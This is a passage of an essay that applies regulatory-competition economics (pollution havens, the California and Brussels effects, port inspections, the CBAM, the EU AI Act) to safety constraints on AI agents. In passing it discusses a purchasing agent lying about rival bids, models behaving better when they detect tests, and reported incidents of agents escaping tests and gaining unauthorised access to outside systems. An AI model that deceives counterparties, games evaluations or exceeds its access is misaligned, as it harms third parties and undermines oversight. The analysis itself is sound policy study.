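The law professor Richard Revesz attacked this argument in 1992 and restated his case in reply to critics in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (Revesz, 1997). He argues that a state that accepts a factory is in effect selling the right to locate there, at a price that includes taxes and the cost of obeying the state's rules. Competition between sellers of most goods benefits society, so he asks why competition between states should be different.

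The table gives each state only two options, but a real state can also cut taxes. Suppose strict rules cost a factory $2 million a year. A strict state could cut each factory's taxes by the same amount, and its factories would have no reason to leave for a lax neighbour. Its residents would then gain 80, compared with 70 under lax rules. Weakening the rules is a wasteful way to attract business because it costs residents $3 million to save a factory $2 million. Competition might still push both states to cut taxes, but the air would stay clean.

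Revesz relies on a more general model that the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab published in 1988. In it, investors can move their money freely between states, while workers stay where they are. Competition drives the tax on business down to the cost of the public services that businesses use, such as police and fire protection. Each state then allows more pollution only as long as the extra wages are worth more to its residents than the harm. Oates and Schwab prove that the resulting level of pollution is also the best for society as a whole.

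The proof assumes that states tax businesses at the right level. Revesz explains in *Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (1997) that a state forced to tax businesses more heavily, perhaps because it has no better way to pay for public services, gains extra revenue from each investment it attracts, so it will weaken its pollution rules too much. A state that subsidises businesses loses money on each one, so it will make its rules too strict. Market power can also push standards either way. Revesz concludes that there is no general case for national minimum standards, since national maximums might be needed just as often. But the argument shows only that both errors are possible, not that they are equally common.

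Revesz also argues that a national standard may only move the race to other policies. One state might have weak pollution rules and strong worker-safety rules, while another has the reverse, and businesses might find them equally attractive. If Congress makes both adopt strong pollution rules, only the first state becomes more expensive, and it may weaken its worker-safety rules to compensate. If Congress then sets safety standards too, the states can compete over consumer protection or taxes.

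This is a good reason to expect side effects, but a weaker reason not to regulate pollution, because some forms of competition do more damage than others. In the example above, each state would end up with 80 instead of 70 if the two were forced to compete through tax cuts rather than lax pollution rules.

### Pollution that crosses the border

Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, points out that Revesz's conclusion depends on three assumptions: a state's pollution stays within its borders, the state can measure the costs and benefits of its rules, and its politicians do what residents want. The last two are doubtful, since officials can count jobs at a new factory more easily than illnesses from its smoke. Revesz replies that politicians may undervalue clean air even if no factory can move, and that national politicians may make the same mistake.

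When pollution crosses state lines, however, Revesz agrees there is a compelling case for national rules. Suppose half of the $3 million of harm from each factory falls on the next state. Weak rules now cost the factory's own state only $1.5 million, less than the $2 million tax cut needed to offset strict ones. The state will prefer weak rules even though their total harm still exceeds the savings. It may prefer them even if its factories could never leave, so this problem can arise without states competing for business.

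The Clean Air Act made this worse in one respect. It limited pollution in each area's air, and a state could meet the limits by having its factories build taller chimneys, which carried the pollution elsewhere. According to Revesz, the United States had two chimneys higher than 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985, 23 of them higher than 1,000 feet. Regulators later restricted chimney height, but a factory's location can also send its pollution elsewhere. *Downwind and Out* presents evidence that American companies or regulators have strategically placed major polluters where less of the pollution stays within the county or state.

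### What strict rules cost

Engel (1997) objected in *State Environmental Standard-Setting* that the economic case against a race to the bottom had little empirical basis. Researchers have since measured what pollution rules cost and how much business relocates because of them.

The Clean Air Act provides a useful comparison because polluting plants face stricter rules in counties where the air violates a national standard. A new plant in one of these counties must achieve the lowest possible emissions whatever the cost, while regulators elsewhere take cost into account.

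Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing*, used nearly 1.2 million annual plant observations from 1972 to 1993. They estimated that under the stricter rules, polluting plants that stayed open produced 2.6% less with the same labour, capital and materials. This probably understates the loss in productivity, because some of the worst-hit plants closed and others raised their prices, which made their output look larger in the revenue data. After correcting for both, they estimated a loss of 4.8%. This equals about $21 billion a year in 2010 dollars, or 8.8% of manufacturing profits, before counting any benefit from cleaner air.

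Strict rules also affected where companies built. Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, found that the rules reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45% in counties that violated an air quality standard. The rules affected industries with large plants most, and production shifted towards small firms that regulators watched less closely. Becker and Henderson conclude that this shift and the exemptions for large plants built before the rules both added to pollution.

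These figures compare strict counties with lax ones, so the gap can be large even if the country loses no new plants. Suppose strict and lax counties would each have attracted 100 plants, but the rules lead 15 companies to choose a lax county instead. The strict counties then get 85 plants and the lax counties 115, a gap of 26%. A gap of 45% would require about 29 plants to switch. If pollution would cancel more than about 29% of each plant's benefit, a state in the game above would do better to lose those plants than to weaken its rules.

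Some production did move abroad. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, Levinson and Taylor (2008) tested whether weak environmental rules attract dirty industries, using data on American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. For the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest, Levinson and Taylor estimate that these costs changed net imports by an amount equal to more than half of the total growth in trade.

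The effect is hard to see in manufacturing as a whole. Ederington, Levinson and Jenny Minier found that pollution control is a small part of total costs in most industries and has no visible relation to their trade. The industries with the highest pollution-control costs also tend to be the hardest to move. The researchers did find a significant effect on imports from developing countries, and in polluting industries that could relocate easily. High pollution-control costs therefore seem to drive production away mainly when moving is cheap.

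### Cleaner production at home

Between 1990 and 2008, air pollution from American manufacturing fell by 60% while output grew substantially. Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, found that most of the fall came from making the same kinds of products with less pollution. If companies had cut pollution mainly by sending dirty work such as steelmaking abroad, most of the fall would have come from American factories switching to cleaner products.

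To find out why, they built a model of how firms respond to regulation, productivity and trade. It expresses all pollution rules as a single tax on emissions, which they estimate doubled over the period. They calculate that this increase accounts for most of the fall in pollution, and that changes in productivity and trade account for much less.

The researchers inferred the tax from a model, so their estimate of it is less direct than the figure for the fall in emissions. A company that imports a dirty component and assembles the final product at home could also appear to have cleaned up its production. Even so, these figures don't fit a large shift of whole industries to pollution havens. They are compatible with Levinson and Taylor's results, because rules can push some production abroad while considerably cleaning up the much larger part that stays.

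### Do states copy each other's enforcement?

American states do much of the enforcement of national pollution laws, so they can compete by inspecting and fining less even when they can't change the standards. If states copy each other's enforcement, that doesn't by itself prove a race to the bottom, because they may copy increases as well as cuts. Suppose one state cuts its inspections from 100 a year to 80, its neighbour does the same, and the first state then returns to 100. If states copy both cuts and increases, the neighbour also returns to 100. If they copy only cuts, the neighbour stays at 80, and even temporary cuts gradually weaken enforcement everywhere.

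In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) looked for this pattern in the enforcement of air, water and hazardous-waste laws from 1985 to 2000. States did respond to the states they competed with for investment, but they followed them toward stricter as well as weaker enforcement, even when this would presumably make them less attractive to business.

Other researchers got different answers. Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, studied surface mining and found that states adjusted their enforcement when it was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was laxer. Fredriksson and Millimet studied companies' pollution-control costs and found nearly the opposite, in that states responded only to stricter rivals. Konisky, who reviews their work in *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (2007),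 suspected that a race to the bottom among the most vulnerable states might not show up in such averages. He found that states with small economies responded somewhat more to their competitors, but slow growth, mobile industries and dependence on polluting industries made no clear difference.

A newer study makes the pessimistic answer more likely. Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, examined 35 years of enforcement and found the downward pattern in both surface mining and air pollution. The pattern in mining was stronger under Republican presidents. The study covers a much longer period than Konisky's earlier work, but it doesn't include water or hazardous waste.

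Many states have passed laws that forbid their own environmental agencies to set stricter limits than the federal government does, so the federal minimum is also the maximum in those states. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, found that economic competition between states helped spread these laws.

All of these studies cover states that already have to apply national standards, so they don't show how far competition would have weakened pollution rules without those standards. They do suggest that states may enforce a national rule less while its text stays the same.

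### Can strict rules pay for themselves?

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more productive by forcing them to rethink how they work. Economists distinguish a weak version of this hypothesis, that regulation leads to more innovation, from a strong version, that the innovation more than covers the cost of compliance.

Suppose a rule makes a factory spend $5 million on filters. While redesigning its process to fit them, the factory finds a way to save $3 million on fuel. The rule has produced a useful innovation, as the weak version predicts, but the factory is still $2 million worse off. The strong version would require savings of more than $5 million, as well as an explanation of why managers who wanted to make money hadn't already looked for those savings.

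The evidence favours the weak version. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation* (2024) describes a study by Lanoie and colleagues that tested both versions. Regulation raised spending on research and development, but its overall effect on business performance was negative. Greenstone and colleagues' results for American manufacturing also count against the strong version, except that rules on carbon monoxide seemed to raise productivity, especially in refineries.

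American air rules may not have been a fair test of Porter's idea. During the period Greenstone and colleagues studied, regulators usually told plants which equipment to install, instead of setting a limit and letting each plant find the cheapest way to meet it. A plant has less room to innovate when the regulator has chosen the solution.

Claude Code's auto mode resembles Porter's account, although no law required it. Manual approval was burdensome, which led engineers to develop a safeguard that was both quicker and more effective. A purchasing agent's honesty rule is harder to improve this way, because its main cost is the discounts the agent could have got by lying.

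### Charging imports for their carbon

A government can also keep a costly rule by charging importers what the rule would have added to the cost of producing their goods. The European Union makes many of its factories pay for the carbon dioxide they emit. Economists call it carbon leakage when a European steelmaker closes because of this expense and a foreign one produces the same steel without paying. Europe then loses the business with no benefit to the climate.

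The EU's answer is a border charge on aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. It entered its definitive phase on 1 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. Companies that import at least 50 tonnes of these goods a year must declare the emissions from making them and surrender a matching number of certificates the following September, according to ICAP, a forum for governments that put a price on carbon.

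The price of a certificate follows the EU's carbon price. S&P Global's *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (2026) reports a price of €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide for the first quarter of 2026. If making a tonne of steel released two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the full charge would be about €151. Importers will owe less at first because European producers still receive some free emission allowances, which the EU is gradually withdrawing.

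By December 2026, importers had built up eleven months of obligations but had not bought any certificates, because sales begin in February 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether the charge will keep production in Europe.

The charge has some predictable weaknesses. A foreign company with one clean and one dirty steelworks can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel elsewhere, without reducing its emissions. The charge also doesn't help European steelmakers compete outside the EU. A package that the Commission published in December 2025 addresses some of these problems, according to EY's *European Commission publishes provisional Implementing Acts and their Annexes regarding CBAM* (2025). It includes an extension to more goods, measures against evasion, and a temporary fund for energy-intensive industries.

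Swire had seen other difficulties with an American state charging for pollution in another. It would have to monitor factories outside its territory, and its own producers would lobby for a higher charge than the difference in costs justified. American courts would probably also strike down the charge as discrimination against other states' goods. A government can much more easily require products sold in its territory to meet its standards, and such standards sometimes spread to other places.

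### How easily an AI agent could move

Evidence from American manufacturing suggests that a constraint with a real but modest cost can last if the law imposes it on everyone in the market. Plants in counties with stricter pollution rules became almost 5% less productive, and many new plants opened elsewhere, but the rules survived and pollution fell. An approval rule that applied to every company buying server parts would likewise put none of them at a disadvantage.

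Polluting industries often stayed, however, because their plants were hard to move. But companies can move AI agents far more cheaply than factories. If moving a factory costs $100 million and saves $2 million a year in compliance costs, the move takes 50 years to pay for itself. Suppose the purchasing company could avoid an honesty law by spending $1,000 to run its agent from another country. If the agent's lies saved an extra $5,000 a month, the company would recover the money in about six days.

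A law that applied to sellers in any country would remove the reason to relocate, somewhat as the EU's carbon border charge is meant to, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector can use a plant's fuel and production records to estimate the carbon released in making steel. To check whether a rival bid was real, an inspector would probably need the agent's messages and the company's other offers, which might both be abroad.

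A version of the tall-chimney problem also applies to the honesty rule. If a company's agents deceive foreign sellers, the company's country shares in the savings while the harm falls abroad. Its government has little reason to forbid the lies, even if no company would move to escape the law. The sellers' government has a reason to act but may not be able to enforce its laws against the company, so Revesz's argument supports a common rule here.

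Exempting existing agents would be riskier than exempting old factories. An exempt factory has limited capacity and eventually wears out, but a company could make thousands of copies of an exempt agent. Unless the law treated each new copy as a new agent, the exemption could cover most of the market.

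## Trade standards: when strict rules spread through markets

A government that can't regulate a foreign factory can still block imports that don't meet its standards. Producers who want to keep selling there have to meet those standards, and some end up meeting them everywhere. Competition for customers, which is supposed to weaken strict rules, can therefore help spread them.

### The California effect

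The political scientist David Vogel named the spread of strict rules through markets the California effect. Car emissions are the main example in Ma and Woods's (2022) public radio interview with him. Los Angeles had very bad air pollution when Congress was passing the Clean Air Act, and Congress let California set stricter emissions limits on new cars than the rest of the country had.

California was too large a car market for manufacturers to ignore its emission limits. Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009), in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, describe how carmakers adapted whole plants to these limits because they wanted to produce on a large scale, so cars sold elsewhere became cleaner too. By the 1980s German carmakers had also adapted, since California took half of the cars they exported to the United States. They then joined Germany's environmental movement in lobbying for similar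 limits at home and in the rest of the European Community, because they had already paid for cleaner cars and didn't want to compete with dirtier imports.

In a race to the bottom, a company that pays for a safeguard tries to drop it. The German carmakers couldn't do that without losing the California market, so they tried to make their rivals pay too. Anthropic has similarly called for industry-wide limits, which would bind its competitors to restraints Anthropic says it wants anyway, although no foreign market forced it to want them.

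Whether a carmaker cleans up all its cars depends on what a second version would cost. Suppose cleaner equipment adds $200 to the cost of each car, while making a separate dirty version for other markets costs an extra $50 million a year. A company that sells 100,000 cars outside California would pay $20 million to clean them all, so it makes only clean cars. A company that sells 400,000 would pay $80 million and would rather make both versions. In general, a producer that wants to stay in the strict market will make a single version if

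*nc* < *K*

where *n* is the number of units it sells elsewhere, *c* is the extra cost of meeting the standard for each unit, and *K* is the cost of keeping a second version.

Car emission standards spread widely. Saikawa (2013), in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*, studied 129 countries over twenty years and found what looked like a race to the top, in poor countries as well as rich ones. Saikawa attributes this to governments trying to keep their industries competitive under pressure from importing countries. But California's influence doesn't seem to extend to pollution policy in general. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a ‘California effect’ in US environmental policymaking?*, looked at total spending on pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played at best a minor role.

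### Rules about products and rules about production

Car emission limits are a product standard, which covers the product itself, while a process standard covers how it is made. An official in California can measure a car's exhaust, but nobody can tell from a shirt whether the factory fired a worker for joining a union. Greenhill and colleagues add that world trade rules generally don't let a country block imports because of how they were produced abroad, with a few exceptions, such as goods made by prisoners.

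Process standards can spread if customers ask for them. ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental standard, requires a company to set up procedures for finding and reducing the harm it does to the environment, but sets no limit on pollution. An outside auditor checks that people follow the procedures. Prakash and Potoski (2006), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, followed 108 countries for seven years and found that trade encouraged companies to adopt the standard if their country's main export markets had adopted it. Even a lot of trade with customers who don't care about the standard would not create this pressure.

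A certificate is of little use if companies don't change their behavior. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash) examined about 3,700 American facilities and found that those that adopted the ISO 14001 environmental standard complied better with government regulations. However, *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law* (Potoski and Prakash, 2014) found that the standard's effect on pollution depends on how strict a country's own laws are, so the same certificate can mean different things in different countries. Auditors who compete for clients may also be lenient.

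Some rules for AI agents resemble product standards. An inspector can talk to an agent to check whether it tells people that it is an AI. A rule about how a developer trains or contains its models is a process standard, and an inspector needs access to the company to enforce it. The purchasing agent's honesty rule falls between the two, because the seller receives the lie in a message but exposing it requires the buyer's records.

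Companies can cheat on product tests too. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. AI models that behave better when they detect a test create the same problem, even if nobody designed them to do it.

### Labour rights on paper and in factories

Greenhill and colleagues examined whether labour rights, which concern how goods are made, could spread through trade as car standards had. They studied 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002, using separate scores for each country's laws on unions, collective bargaining and strikes, and for what governments and employers did in practice. For each country, they also averaged the scores of the countries that bought its exports, giving more weight to those that bought more.

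Suppose a country sends 60% of its exports to a place that scores 25 for its laws and 40% to one that scores 15, so its customers average 21. If it shifted a fifth of its total exports from the laxer customer to the stricter one, the average would rise to 23. According to the study's estimates, its own score would be about 0.6 points higher three years later, on a scale from 0 to 28.5. The overall amount of trade had no clear effect.

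That influence is modest and can be hard to see in individual countries. In a random sample of seven countries, the Democratic Republic of Congo had the export customers with the strongest labour laws, mainly because it sent 68% of its exports to Belgium, but its own labour laws were the weakest of the seven.

The effect on labour practices was less than half as large as the effect on laws, and it was statistically significant only after three years. Greenhill and colleagues had expected this gap because foreign customers and campaigners will notice a new law, but enforcing it costs a government more and is harder for outsiders to check. Trade agreements with enforceable human rights conditions were also associated with better labour laws but not clearly with better practices. Agreements with unenforceable conditions were associated with neither.

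Cambodia did better because outsiders inspected its factories. From 1999 to 2004, the United States let Cambodia sell it more textiles in return for a guarantee that Cambodia would enforce its labour laws. Monitors from the International Labour Organization helped oversee the factories, and Greenhill and colleagues cite studies that found a high level of workers' rights there, though not perfect compliance. Cambodia earned 80% of its export income from textiles and clothing, so it had an unusually strong reason to cooperate.

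Countries also compete for investment, which may push standards down instead of up. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that when labour standards fell in other countries, a country's own standards tended to fall too. The link was stronger for enforcement than for laws, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak.

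An earlier draft, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (2011), which covers 148 countries, estimates that a country would lower its overall score by about 0.4 points if every other country lowered its own by one point. Ratifying the main international conventions on unions was associated with better laws but worse practices, perhaps because some governments signed to please foreigners and then ignored violations.

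These estimates depend heavily on how the analysis accounts for the general decline in labour standards. The researchers allowed for it with a steady downward trend. When they allowed for each year separately instead, the result reversed, and countries appeared to move strongly in opposite directions. Davies and Vadlamannati give a reasonable explanation. Each country is compared with an average that excludes its own score, so within any one year strict countries automatically face a lower average than lax ones. But because the result changes sign so easily, it is weak evidence about how strong the race is.

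Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, raise a different objection, that earlier studies mixed countries' responses to cuts in labour standards elsewhere with their responses to improvements. Konisky had already dealt with this problem in American pollution enforcement. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi examined how countries responded when labour practices worsened among their closest export competitors, and found no evidence of a race to the bottom over nearly three decades. Their result concerns competition for export markets, so Davies and Vadlamannati could still be right about competition for investment.

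Foreign customers seem to have more influence over written policies than over practices they would have to inspect in person. Similarly, a developer could satisfy its customers by publishing a policy against deceiving third parties. Deployers could keep the honesty rule in every prompt while the agents followed it less and less, as El and Zou's models did.

### Ships that choose their own law

Shipping companies can choose a lenient law, but they can't avoid the ports that inspect their ships. A ship is subject to the safety and labour laws of the country where its owner registers it. Many owners register their ships in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, which earn fees from foreign owners with no other connection to them. Critics call these registrations flags of convenience. Choosing a registry is like choosing a state to incorporate in, except that much of the risk falls on sailors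 and people who live near the coast, who, unlike shareholders, don't get to vote on the choice.

But a ship has to enter ports to earn money. Under an agreement that European maritime authorities signed in Paris in 1982, officials inspect foreign ships against international standards, whatever flag they fly, and can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it. The authorities share their results and publish lists of how ships under each flag perform. Ships under flags with poor records can expect more inspections, so owners who choose a lax flag lose time.

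Inspections have to be frequent enough to cancel the savings from a lenient flag. Suppose the flag saves an owner $100,000 a year, and a detention costs $150,000 in repairs and lost business. If ports detain one in three such ships each year, the owner loses $50,000 on average and still gains $50,000 from the flag. The flag stops being worthwhile only when ports detain more than two in three.

Detention records alone are a poor measure of how much safer the inspections make shipping. Detentions may fall because owners have repaired their ships, or because they have sent the worst ones to ports that seldom inspect. Inspectors on a short visit can also find a broken lifeboat more easily than a false record of the crew's sleep, so ports share some of importers' difficulty with process standards.

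An online marketplace is the closest equivalent to a port for purchasing agents. A marketplace for server parts could require every agent that mentions a rival bid to attach a copy that the marketplace can verify, whichever model the agent runs on and wherever its deployer is. This would help protect sellers there from made-up bids, even if the deployer's government did nothing. But the requirement would work only if deployers needed that marketplace, just as port inspection works because shipowners need the port.

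### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious attempt so far to regulate AI through access to a large market. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

All providers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

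The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that they come under the rules for AI systems and for the models they run on. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it counts as one of the most advanced. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several other European laws that apply to agents at the same time, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability.

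In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to delaying the rules for high-risk systems, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes a shorter grace period for marking content from older systems.

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
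| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties, and the rule that chatbots and agents must tell people they are AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on content from AI systems that were on sale before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

Stand-alone high-risk systems are those used in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that rejects job applicants could therefore be exempt from the stricter rules until the end of 2027.

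The purchasing company's agent is probably not high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act would require it to tell a person selling server parts that it is an AI, but this wouldn't help the seller find out whether the rival bid was real. The Act also bans harmful manipulation, but the Commission's explanation refers to practices reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and a business that gave an undeserved $1,000 discount would have trouble proving such harm. Laws against fraud and misrepresentation seem more useful to the seller. So even if the whole world adopted the AI Act, it would do little to protect the agent's honesty rule.

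### The first enforcement cases

The European Commission can now demand information, test models and require a company to reduce risks. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But it prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers only if those aren't enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

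The first reported use came by early September 2026, when the Commission asked selected developers for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In a harder case, agents broke out of tests during the summer. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

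In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The outcome of any investigation may depend on a research exemption. Some lawyers think it exempts the companies' internal tests from the Act, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.

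This gap matters more for agents than for most products. A carmaker can test a dirty engine in its laboratory without much harm to anyone outside, but an agent with internet access can attack a stranger's computer before its developer has started selling it. A rule that takes effect when a product reaches the market comes too late to prevent that attack.

### Will European rules for agents spread?

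The law professor Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that companies often follow European rules worldwide, even where no treaty or foreign law requires it, if five conditions hold. The regulator must govern a large market, be able to enforce its rules, and want strict ones. The rules must target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it better to follow one standard everywhere than several.

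*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) distinguishes voluntary compliance by companies outside the EU from the adoption of similar rules by other governments. Voluntary compliance can lead governments to adopt such rules, as it did when German carmakers that had adapted to California's rules lobbied for strict limits in Europe.

The EU easily meets the condition on market size, because a developer that left would lose hundreds of millions of potential customers. Its ability to enforce the rules is more doubtful. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees work on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the unit that oversees the most advanced models as small, and says independent experts who could evaluate those models are even scarcer. In March 2026, before the new powers took effect, an official complained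 that larger developers were hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The power to fine a company for refusing to answer should help, but the office will still need people with the expertise to understand the answers.

The EU adopted the AI Act before most governments had comparable rules, but later postponed the part that covers hiring and essential services. Developers who expect further delays have less reason to redesign their products now.

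Whether the target can move depends on whom a rule protects. Consumers stay where they are, so companies that want their business have to follow local rules, according to Revue Européenne du Droit, whereas investors can take their money elsewhere. A developer can't move its European users to another continent, but a deployer can easily move a purchasing agent abroad. The honesty rule therefore meets the condition of a fixed target only if the law applies wherever the seller is.

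The fifth condition matters most in Bradford's theory, and it is also the one on which AI agents differ most from cars. A second car design needs its own parts, tests and perhaps its own production line, while a second set of permissions for an agent may need only one changed setting. Companies that use Claude Code can already choose their own rules for when the agent must ask for approval, and a developer could require approval for European customers while letting customers elsewhere turn it off.

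*K* in the inequality is then close to zero. Suppose a company has ten purchasing agents that deal with sellers outside Europe, and honesty would cost the company $5,000 a month per agent. Using the same honest prompt in every market would cost it $50,000 a month. If it can maintain a separate prompt for Europe for $100 a month, it will keep two prompts.

The calculation changes if the company can't reliably tell which rules apply. A seller in Ohio may belong to a German firm, and a message to an American address may reach someone in Dublin. Suppose an agent saves the company $60,000 a year by lying only to non-Europeans, but mistakenly lies to one European a year. If the law sets a $100,000 penalty for that lie, the company would do better to make the agent honest with everyone. This uncertainty could spread a strict rule even though the software can easily follow different rules in different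 markets.

Constraints trained into a model are more like a car design. If training and testing a separate European version costs $20 million a year, and the constraint loses the developer only $5 million in sales elsewhere, selling one version everywhere is cheaper. Risk assessments are also hard to confine to one region, because a developer that tests whether a model can help make biological weapons learns the answer for every country. The EU's rules for general-purpose models are therefore more likely to spread than its rules for particular uses of agents. Even then, the developer might switch off some safeguards, such as classifiers, for customers outside the EU, since classifiers are usually separate from the model.

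There is some sign that the EU's rules are spreading this way. The Commission reports that most of the companies behind the most advanced models have signed its code of practice and are applying it, and these companies sell largely the same models worldwide. But the leading developers had safety frameworks before the Act's duties applied, so it is hard to say how much the companies' behaviour would change if the EU dropped its rules.

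Companies have also kept AI products out of Europe. In 2024 Apple held back several AI features there, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and Meta said it wouldn't release a new model in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so they are poor evidence about the Act's effects. But they do show that AI companies can treat Europe separately, which means a company can also limit a safeguard to European customers.

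## When constrained agents survive: a model and its tests

A safety constraint can pay for itself if trading partners pay extra for it, or if dropping it exposes the deployer to penalties. Let *c* be the cost of the constraint, now in dollars per deal. Let *r* be the premium a trading partner will pay for it, and *q* the chance that the partner can see that the agent has it. Let *p* be the chance that someone catches a breach, and *L* the deployer's loss when that happens. An agent with the constraint gives up *c* and gains *qr* on average, while an agent without it loses *pL* on average. If deployers copy the agents that earn most, the constraint persists when

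*qr* + *pL* > *c*

In this example, a constraint costs $5 a deal, the premium is $8, and there is a 2% chance of detection, with a loss of $100. If trading partners can see the constraint a quarter of the time, the left side is $2 + $2 = $4, which is less than the cost, so the constrained agent is at a disadvantage. If they can see it half the time, the left side is $4 + $2 = $6, and the same agent has an advantage. The table gives the left side for other values, to compare with the $5 cost.

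| Chance that partners see the constraint | No breaches caught | 2% caught | 5% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $2 | $5 |
| 25% | $2 | $4 | $7 |
| 50% | $4 | $6 | $9 |
| 100% | $8 | $10 | $13 |

These margins are narrow, so selection would act slowly. If an unconstrained agent earns $100 a deal before penalties and $98 after them, a constrained agent earns $97 when *q* is 25%. Constrained agents' share of the population would then fall from 90% to 50% in about 214 generations. When *q* is 50%, a constrained agent earns $99, and their share would grow at almost the same speed.

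The formula also assumes that an unconstrained agent takes the same risk on every deal. Suppose the chance of detection is 10% on half its deals and zero on the rest. The average is 5%, so with a loss of $100 when caught, the expected loss per deal is $5, which cancels the $5 gain. But an agent that cheats only when nobody can catch it still gains an average of $2.50 a deal. So *p* should be the chance of detection on the deals where the agent would choose to cheat, which is probably lower than the average.

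### Losses that the deployer cannot pay

A deployer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a constraint prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in ten million deals and cost strangers $1 billion. The accident costs an average of $100 a deal, so a constraint that costs $5 a deal is well worth having. But a company with $10 million in assets can lose only $10 million, or an average of $1 a deal, so it saves money by dropping the constraint. It could reduce its exposure further by putting each agent in a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

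Experience won't correct the mistake either. A company that makes 1,000 purchases a month would wait more than 800 years on average for its first accident. And if an accident did enough damage to stop courts and markets from working, even a rich company might never have to pay.

Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap. An insurer that had to cover the whole $1 billion would charge at least $100 a deal for an agent without the constraint and much less for one with it. The rare loss would become a regular bill, which a manager comparing agents would notice. This works only if the insurer can tell the two agents apart. If it can't, it would charge the same premium for both, and the deployer would have even less reason to keep the constraint because the insurer pays for the accident.

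Insurers have instead been moving away from AI. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over claims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy changes to build a working AI insurance market in the United States. An exclusion leaves the loss with the deployer, which gives a company more reason to be careful if it can pay, but leaves its victims worse off if it can't.

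The law adds uncertainty about who pays. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. Ordinary laws against fraud and negligence still apply to deployers, but it may be unclear who is responsible when one company's agent passes a task to another's and the second agent exceeds its instructions.

The purchasing company's honesty rule has a different problem. The company could easily repay a $1,000 discount, but *p* is close to zero.

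### Honesty that nobody can see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows, with the example of used cars, that hidden quality can destroy a market. Owners know whether their cars are good and buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. Owners of good cars then keep them. This lowers the average quality of the cars on sale, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw.

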